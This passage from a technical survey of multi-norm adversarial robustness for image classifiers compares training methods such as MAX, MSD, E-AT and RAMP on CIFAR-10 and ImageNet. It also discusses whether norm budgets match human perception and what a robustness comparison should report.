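Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments suggest a much milder conflict. With budgets of 4/255 in l-infinity and 7.84 in l1, networks trained for one norm reached 71.0% and 66.2% in their own norms, so without any conflict a single network might have reached a union accuracy of 66.2%. The best one reached 61.1%. It also had 100% accuracy on the training images, which they take as evidence of a wider gap between robustness on training and test images. If so, the network could fit both attacks at once but had difficulty generalising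 to test images.

### Methods for training against several norms

The two simplest methods, AVG and MAX, also come from Tramèr and Boneh. Both attack each training image separately in every norm. AVG then minimises the average of the resulting losses, while MAX minimises only the largest. MAX matches union accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if no attack on it succeeds.

Multi steepest descent (MSD) builds one perturbation and lets it switch norms along the way. As Croce and Hein describe it, each step of the attack does the following:

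1. Compute the input gradient once.
2. Try the best step for each norm, spreading the l1 step over several of the largest gradient entries.
3. Keep whichever of the three gives the highest loss.

Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) is cheaper. It picks one norm at random for each batch of images.

Croce and Hein's method, extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), uses no l2 attacks; each batch gets either an l-infinity or an l1 attack. When the starting network is already robust in one norm, each attack's probability is proportional to the network's recent error rate against it. If the network has recently misclassified 60% of l1-attacked images and 40% of l-infinity-attacked images, the next attack is in l1 with probability 0.6.

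The case for skipping l2 comes from linear classifiers. Let $m$ be the margin and $w$ its gradient. If the classifier withstands both attacks, then $m\ge\epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1$ and $m\ge\epsilon_1\|w\|_\infty$. Multiplying the two, and using the fact that $\|w\|_2^2\le\|w\|_1\|w\|_\infty$, gives

$$\frac{m}{\|w\|_2} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\epsilon_1\,\epsilon_\infty}.$$

The left-hand side is the l2 distance to the decision boundary. For the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the right-hand side is 0.61, which is slightly less than the 0.6178 that Croce and Hein report and above the l2 budget of 0.5. For an arbitrary classifier, robustness in the two extreme norms guarantees an l2 distance of only 0.22.

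Deep networks seem to behave more like the linear case here. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a network with several pairs of budgets, from $\epsilon_\infty = 16/255$ and $\epsilon_1 = 6$ to $\epsilon_\infty = 4/255$ and $\epsilon_1 = 24$, that all give the same value of $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$. The general guarantee varies between 0.13 and 0.44 over these pairs, but the l2 accuracy curves were nearly the same.

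Tramèr and Boneh's mixed attacks use a share of the l-infinity budget and the remaining share of the l1 budget on the same image. Against a linear classifier, a mixed attack is never stronger than the better of the two pure attacks. On CIFAR-10, mixing lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%, which is close to the linear prediction of no further drop, but not negligible.

RAMP, a method from Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, starts from the observation that fine-tuning an l-infinity-trained network on l1 attacks wipes out much of its l-infinity robustness within one epoch. It tries to prevent this as follows:

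1. Pick the two norms whose balls have the largest volume. For the customary CIFAR-10 budgets these are l-infinity and l1.
2. Attack each image in both norms, and train on the attack with the higher loss.
3. For images that the network still gets right under the l-infinity attack, add a penalty on the difference between its outputs under the two attacks.
4. After each epoch, compare this update of the parameters with the update that ordinary training would have made. In layers where the two point in broadly the same direction, mix in some of the ordinary update.

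The last step is there to recover clean accuracy.

### Union accuracy and its cost on CIFAR-10

The networks below have the same architecture and budgets as the single-norm networks above. The RAMP row comes from Jiang and Singh, and the other rows come from Croce and Hein, who measured the training times while fine-tuning. An epoch of l-infinity training took 151 seconds.

| Method | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
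|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
| AVG | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% | – |

Every method has at least roughly twice the 22.1% union accuracy of the best single-norm network. The differences between the methods are small by comparison. RAMP beats MAX by 0.6 points, which is about as much as repeated runs vary. With a lower weight on its penalty, RAMP matched MAX's 44.0% union accuracy and had 82.1% clean accuracy, so its advantage may lie more in clean accuracy than in robustness.

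Union accuracy is never more than 1.7 points below l-infinity accuracy in this table. Nearly every image classified correctly under the l-infinity attack is also classified correctly under the other two, so l-infinity accuracy largely determines union accuracy. A network trained only for l-infinity had 48.1%, and by that measure adding robustness in two further norms with RAMP lowers accuracy by 3.5 points. The drop in l1 is larger, at 11 points below the l1-trained network.

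Clean accuracy falls as union accuracy rises. MAX's union accuracy is 3.9 points higher than AVG's, but its clean accuracy is 4.2 points lower. AVG has slightly higher clean accuracy than the l-infinity-trained network. All three networks have clean accuracy well below the l2-trained network's 88.9%.

### Fine-tuning from one norm to another

A network trained for robustness in one norm can be a good starting point for training in another, even if it has almost no measurable robustness there. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a large CIFAR-10 network that had 65.6% accuracy under l-infinity attacks and 8.1% under l1 attacks. After three epochs of training against l1 attacks alone, its l1 accuracy rose to 70.2%. The previous best, 60.3%, came from a much smaller network trained without extra data. Fine-tuning an undefended network did not give competitive results, so adversarial training in the first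 norm must have taught the network something useful for robustness in the second.

Fine-tuning in a new norm reduces robustness in the original one, though. After the l1 fine-tuning, l-infinity accuracy was down to 33.9%. When a small l1-trained network was fine-tuned against l-infinity attacks, its l-infinity accuracy rose from 22.0% to 44.2%, but its l1 accuracy fell from 60.3% to 25.4%.

Fine-tuning with E-AT preserves more robustness in both norms. After three epochs, the large network had a robust accuracy of 54.3% in l-infinity and 58.3% in l1, with a union accuracy of 51.2%. Jiang and Singh later raised the union accuracy to 53.3% by fine-tuning the same network with RAMP, which left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 90.6% compared with the original 90.7%.

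The trade-off was worse on ImageNet. XCiT-S, another vision transformer, started with 72.8% clean accuracy, 41.7% l-infinity accuracy and 2.7% l1 accuracy. One epoch of RAMP raised l1 accuracy to 30.0% and union accuracy to 29.1%, but clean accuracy fell to 66.0% and l-infinity accuracy to 35.7%. E-AT kept clean accuracy higher, at 68.4%, but reached only 23.4% union accuracy.

### What happens at other budgets

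Jiang and Singh also trained CIFAR-10 networks at two less common sets of budgets. *S2O* uses the same two sets and adds to RAMP a penalty on correlations between a network's weights. Each set gives the budgets for l-infinity, l2 and l1, in that order.

| Method | Clean, (2/255, 0.5, 12) | Union | Clean, (8/255, 1.5, 12) | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 87.2% | 55.4% | 83.5% | 25.5% |
| MAX | 85.6% | 56.4% | 74.6% | 35.6% |
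| RAMP | 86.3% | 59.1% | 74.4% | 37.1% |
| RAMP with S2O | 87.1% | 59.9% | 74.9% | 37.5% |

At the second set of budgets, E-AT trails the others by at least 10 points because its accuracy in l2 is only 25.5%. This is expected from the linear argument, since training on the two extreme norms covers an l2 radius of 0.61 and the budget is 1.5. Croce and Hein recommend leaving out l2 only when its budget is within the covered radius, so this comparison tests E-AT outside its intended conditions. The covered radius is also too small at the first set (0.31 against 0.5), but l1 is the hardest norm there, so the gap in l2 does not hurt E-AT's result.

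The penalty in S2O adds 0.8 and 0.4 points. Neither 59.9% nor 37.5% is comparable with RAMP's 44.6% at the customary budgets, because one was measured at an easier set of budgets and the other at a harder set.

### An average that goes by the name of union

In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train two copies of a network, one against l-infinity attacks and one against l2 attacks, so that neither has to learn from conflicting attacks. They keep a running average of the two copies' parameters and use it as the final network. From epoch 75 on, they periodically reset both copies to that average so the copies don't drift too far apart. A three-copy version adds a copy trained on clean images.

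On CIFAR-10, the two-copy version with a ResNet-18 had 86.9% clean accuracy, 46.2% under AutoAttack in l-infinity and 65.1% in l2. Wang and colleagues report its "union" robustness as 55.7%, which is the average of the two AutoAttack accuracies. The true union accuracy can't exceed the lower of the two, 46.2%. The tests don't include l1.

The difference is large enough to reverse a conclusion. By the same measure, their ordinary l-infinity-trained network scores 50.7%, which looks better than RAMP's 44.6%, but a similar network in Croce and Hein's experiments had a true union accuracy of 6.3% over three norms.

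The separate accuracies are still informative. In the same experiments, the two-copy network was about as accurate as MSD against l-infinity perturbations, 6.1 points more accurate against l2 perturbations and 4.0 points more accurate on clean images. However, some of the other baselines look weak. Wang and colleagues' E-AT network had 72.7% accuracy on clean images and 35.0% against l-infinity perturbations, whereas Croce and Hein got 81.9% and 43.0% with a similar network.

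*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports true union accuracy over l-infinity, l2 and l1. Its method combines several expert networks from a curve through parameter space and chooses how to use them for each image. Union accuracy was 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD, and 39.7% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 35.8%. Clean accuracy also improved, so the extra experts seem to reduce the trade-off a little.

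### Attacks outside the training norms

Croce and Hein also tested CIFAR-10 networks against eight kinds of attack that the networks had not been trained on, including l0 attacks, small patches, JPEG and elastic attacks, and artificial snow and fog. These networks were wider than the ones in the earlier tables.

| Trained against | l0 | Patches | JPEG | Elastic | All eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
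| l-infinity | 7.3% | 21.6% | 5.1% | 59.4% | 2.0% |
| l2 | 13.2% | 25.0% | 14.0% | 56.6% | 4.5% |
| l1 | 40.9% | 41.3% | 25.5% | 53.3% | 8.6% |
| Three norms (MAX) | 35.1% | 34.6% | 33.5% | 58.5% | 15.3% |
| Two norms (E-AT) | 39.5% | 37.7% | 38.7% | 58.6% | 15.9% |

Robustness to l0 attacks and patches comes almost entirely from l1 training, as one would expect for attacks that make a few large changes. More surprisingly, training on two or three norms beats training on any one of them by a wide margin in the JPEG column. The networks differ little in their robustness to elastic attacks.

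The last column counts images that are classified correctly under all eight attacks. Training on several norms nearly doubles the best single-norm result, but even the E-AT network fails on 84% of the images.

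## Which norm and budget should an evaluation use?

An evaluation should use the norm that best describes what an attacker could do, and a budget small enough that no allowed change alters what the image shows. Both choices are difficult because no norm measures how different two images look to a person. Norm-bounded tests work best as a minimum standard. A network that fails such a test at a small budget is not robust, but passing doesn't rule out failures on other changes that people would hardly notice.

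### The case for norm-bounded tests

A norm and a budget define exactly which images an attacker may use, so two teams can run the same test and compare their results, and anyone with a stronger attack can correct a published figure. RobustBench began because the field had produced more than 3,000 papers without making clear which defences worked. It first covered l-infinity and l2 because they were the most studied norms. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack's figure looks too high.

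Passing the test is also a minimal requirement. If changing each pixel value by 2/255 makes a network mistake a cat for a truck, the network is wrong, however poorly l-infinity distance matches human vision. The only assumption is that the allowed perturbations leave the true class unchanged.

A perfect replacement for the standard norms would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* for a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Anyone who had such a distance could classify a new image by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

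### What people see

Two images can look alike and still be far apart in every norm. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured the changes in two CIFAR-10 pictures that another team had slightly rotated and shifted to fool a network. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed. The changes had an l-infinity size of at least 0.87 and an l2 length of at least 15.83, more than 30 times the customary l2 budget. Kang and colleagues note that networks trained against l-infinity attacks remain vulnerable to such rotations and shifts, and that attackers have also used stickers and fake eyeglasses.

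Changes of colour or texture can also be large without looking wrong. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports a user study in which people chose between images, where a 50% share for the attacked image would mean that they had no preference. For iterative FGSM, the share fell from 49.7% to 33.2% when the average l-infinity size rose to about 0.35. For larger colour changes it fell only from 47.6% to 43.7%, and for larger texture changes from 43.3% to 40.6%. Neither of the last two drops was statistically significant.

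The reverse failure, in which two images are close in a norm but look different, matters more for choosing a budget. Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label images using one of ten labels. Each person saw either unaltered images, attacked images meant to look unchanged, or attacked images meant to mislead people as well. For MNIST, a team member made the misleading images by hand in a photo editor. For CIFAR-10, an algorithm raised or lowered the structural similarity (SSIM), a standard score of how alike two images look, while keeping the norm fixed. The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

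| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Meant to look unchanged | Meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, between 4% and 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 length of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity size of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In each row, the perturbations in the two kinds of attacked image are about the same size in the stated norm, but people's accuracy on the two kinds differs by 32 to 94 points. The size of a perturbation is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on people unless the budget is very small.

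The l2 budget of 6 on CIFAR-10 is twelve times the usual 0.5, and the l-infinity budget of 0.1, about 25/255, is more than three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. Tramèr and colleagues cite two examples from other teams: a perturbation of 16/255 can make a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, and one of 32/255 can gradually turn CIFAR-10 images into other classes. All these cases exceed 8/255, so they don't settle whether attacks at that budget also mislead people, but they cast doubt on CIFAR-10 defences that aim for robustness at 32/255.

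Other measures of similarity have not solved the problem. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants picked the five images closest to an original from a set of up to 20. They largely agreed with one another, but the l1 norm ranked the images differently. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports that pixel norms, SSIM and distances between a network's internal features all failed to match the point at which people just notice a difference. The l3 norm came closest, though still with a lot of variation. SSIM can also rate pictures of different subjects as more similar than two versions of the same image. Sharif and colleagues found a score of only 0.36 between an image and a slightly transformed copy, but 0.89 between pictures of two different animals.

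### Rounding pixels, then rotating the digit

A network can score well under one norm for reasons that have little to do with recognising objects. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) rounded every MNIST pixel to black or white before passing the image to an ordinary network. In an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. With a rounding threshold of 0.5 and an l-infinity budget of 0.3, an attacker can flip only that 6%, or about 47 of the 784 pixels. Under an l-infinity attack with many steps, the network's error was at most 11.4%, about as good as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Schott and colleagues measured 64% accuracy for a similar network, so the earlier attack may have been too weak.

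A small rotation removed much of this robustness, which an l-infinity test on upright digits would not have revealed. When the researchers rotated each digit by 20° and then ran the same kind of attack, both the rounding network and the network of Mądry and colleagues fell to 65% accuracy. Rotation alone caused less than 5% error, so the drop came from combining the two. Flipping five random pixels as well brought both networks below 50%. One likely reason is that rotating a digit blends neighbouring pixels, which creates more grey values near the threshold.

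Rounding can also erase differences that people see easily. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows a pair of images that people read as a 1 and a 4 but become identical after rounding. A person can see the extra strokes, which are a grey just below 0.5, but the network rounds them to black. The network therefore always gives both images the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

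### Networks that ignore real changes

Robust accuracy counts an answer as correct if it matches the original label. If the perturbation has changed the true class, a network that keeps its answer is wrong but still gets credit. Tramèr and colleagues call such images invariance adversarial examples, and they looked for them on MNIST, where researchers had trained networks to withstand unusually large perturbations. Their automated attack works as follows:

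1. Take a test digit, such as an 8.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize training images of other digits, and pick the result closest to the test digit.
3. For an l0 attack, copy over only the groups of pixels needed to change the digit. For an l-infinity attack, move every pixel towards the chosen image as far as the budget allows.

Forty people then classified the images, mixed with unmodified digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit. The l0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images, changing an average of 25.9 pixels in those 55. The l-infinity attack succeeded on 21 of 100 images at a budget of 0.3 and on 37 at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited images by hand, the success rate at 0.4 rose to 88%.

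The next table shows how often several networks agreed with people on the images the automated attack successfully changed. Binary-ABS is a defence from Schott and colleagues that rounds pixels and compares the image with a model of each digit.

| Network | l0 images | l-infinity images, 0.3 | l-infinity images, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained against l-infinity attacks, 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
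| Trained against l2 attacks, 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

All the defended networks agreed with people less often than the undefended one did. However, the l-infinity figures come from only 21 images, so 33% is seven images. The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 version of the experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues reported that the undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the l0 images, slightly below the l-infinity-trained network's 56%, and on 0% of the l-infinity images.

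Tramèr and colleagues provided better evidence by varying the training budget. They trained one series of networks against l-infinity attacks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and another against l1 attacks with budgets from 0 to 15. Networks trained with larger budgets were more robust in the usual sense but agreed less with people. Even networks trained with l-infinity budgets below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones on these images.

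A proof of robustness guarantees only that a network's label stays the same, so even a correct proof does not prevent errors when a perturbation changes the label people would give. One network in the study had a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at an l-infinity budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that budget, including those that had failed to change people's minds, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's label only 63% of the time. On 50 handmade images, it matched people's label 12% of the time.

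Such networks can still have high clean accuracy, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to features that predict the label well in the dataset but not in general. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST, where all the digits are centred and upright, but a poor clue to handwritten 8s in general.

A simplified version of their mathematical example has two features. Let the true class $z$ be $-1$ or $1$, and let

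$$x_1 = \frac z2, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} z & \text{for 95\% of the images in the dataset,}\\ -z & \text{for the rest.}\end{cases}$$

The sign of $x_1$ defines the class. A classifier that uses only the sign of $x_2$ has 95% robust accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.99, because reversing that sign takes a change of more than 1. But a change of just over 0.5 reverses the sign of $x_1$ and therefore the true class, so a classifier would score higher on this test by ignoring $x_1$.

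Adding small rotations and shifts during training made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained with large l-infinity budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

The largest sensible budget for an image is just below the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its true class. This limit varies from image to image, and Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than other pairs. Budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 on MNIST exceed this limit for many digits.

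Customary l2 budgets on ImageNet look much safer. In one example, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a perturbation of l2 length 19, while the usual budget is 2 or 3. A budget of 3 is enough to change all three colour values by 0.5 in only twelve pixels, so an object would have to be tiny to disappear. At much larger budgets, the norm can't distinguish harmless changes from those that alter what the image shows. Jacobsen and colleagues turned a tennis ball into a strawberry with an l2 length of 23.2, while a nearly invisible perturbation of the same photograph had a length of 24.3. A network that kept its prediction under every perturbation up to 24.3 would therefore still classify the strawberry as a tennis ball.

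### The best scores on RobustBench

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* listed these networks as the best on RobustBench:

| Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All three use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network's internal features after training. The leaderboard's newest entries also date from 2024.

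The leaderboard has no l2 ranking for ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues tested ten ImageNet networks at an l2 budget of 3, and the best had 34.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 31.3% under their own ensemble of attacks. All ten had trained against l-infinity attacks, so a network trained against l2 attacks might do considerably better.

As with the 2021 scores, the l2 and l-infinity budgets on CIFAR-10 aren't comparable, so the higher l2 figure doesn't show that l2 robustness is easier to achieve. *VanillaBench* also attributes the smaller loss of clean accuracy for l2 to its weaker budget. The clean accuracy of the 20 l2 networks on the leaderboard averages 7.7 points below that of the best ordinary network, compared with 12.0 points for the 98 l-infinity networks.

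Testing one network in both norms makes the problem clearer. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on two CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s from the same earlier paper.

| Trained against | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity attacks | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| l2 attacks | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |

The first network scores higher in l2 than in l-infinity, even though it never trained against l2 attacks. On ImageNet, by contrast, the network with 34.3% in l2 has 51.3% in l-infinity. The scores differ this way because the l2 budget is easier to withstand than the l-infinity budget on the first dataset and harder on ImageNet. Comparing networks within a column is fair because both are tested against the same attacks. The l-infinity-trained network leads by 13.5 points in l-infinity but trails by 11.4 in l2 and 37.8 in l1.

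### What a comparison should report

A reader needs at least the following to judge whether one defence is better than another:

- The norm, the budget and the pixel scale. A budget of 0.031 means 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the code first divides them by a standard deviation of 0.25, the same number allows a change of only about 2/255.
- Clean accuracy, along with that of an ordinary network of the same design. *VanillaBench* found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and norm.
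- Robust accuracy over a range of budgets, starting well below the customary one and stopping before the true class changes.
- Accuracy under attacks in norms that the defence did not use in training, including a sparse attack such as l1 or l0.
- A baseline that trained for the norm of each test. An undefended network is too easy to beat, and so is a network trained for another norm.

The report should also name the attacks, include checks for gradient masking, and give the number of test images. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a lead of one or two points may be due to chance.

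The range of budgets matters because the ranking of two defences can reverse as the budget changes. Scionis and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 network that led another by 71.1% to 58.9% at the usual l2 budget but fell behind at larger ones. The second network had been trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together. On ImageNet, all ten networks moved at least two places in the l-infinity ranking as the budget changed.

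Scionis and colleagues propose summarising each curve in a single number, the Defense Optimality Index. If $\rho(\epsilon)$ is a network's robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$, the index is

$$\frac{\int \rho(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon}{\int \rho^*(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon},$$

where $\rho^*$ is the curve of an imaginary network that matches the most robust network in the comparison on every image. The two ResNet-18s score 70.7% and 54.5% in l-infinity, and 56.4% and 82.0% in l2, so the order still depends on the norm. The index removes the need to pick one budget, but the integral runs until even the imaginary network fails on every image. It may therefore reward stability at budgets large enough to change the true class, and it is safer to publish the curve as well.

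To see how these rules work together, suppose that two teams propose new gradient penalties for CIFAR-10. Defence A penalises the gradient's l1 norm, which matches l-infinity attacks, and defence B penalises its l2 norm. The table also includes two adversarially trained baselines with the same architecture, and all its figures are made up.

| Network | Clean | l-infinity, 2/255 | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.25 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 |
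|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 83% | 75% | 46% | 71% | 58% | 7% |
| Defence B | 89% | 77% | 27% | 80% | 67% | 24% |
| Adversarial training, l-infinity | 84% | 76% | 48% | 72% | 60% | 6% |
| Adversarial training, l2 | 89% | 78% | 29% | 81% | 69% | 25% |

A is 19 points ahead of B under l-infinity at 8/255 but 9 points behind under l2 at 0.5, so a paper that tested only one of these settings would rank them differently depending on which it chose. The order also depends on the budget within l-infinity. B leads by 2 points at 2/255, because its higher clean accuracy matters more at that budget.

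In the l2 test, B loses by 2 points to the network trained for l2 but beats the l-infinity-trained network by 7, so a comparison with only the l-infinity-trained network would make the penalty look successful. A also loses by 2 points to the baseline for its own norm. Neither penalty improves on adversarial training, though both might still be worth using if they train faster.

Penalty A is better than penalty B against an attacker who can make only faint changes across the whole image, up to 8/255 per value. If the attacker might use any of the three norms at the usual budgets, union accuracy is at most 7% with A and at most 24% with B.
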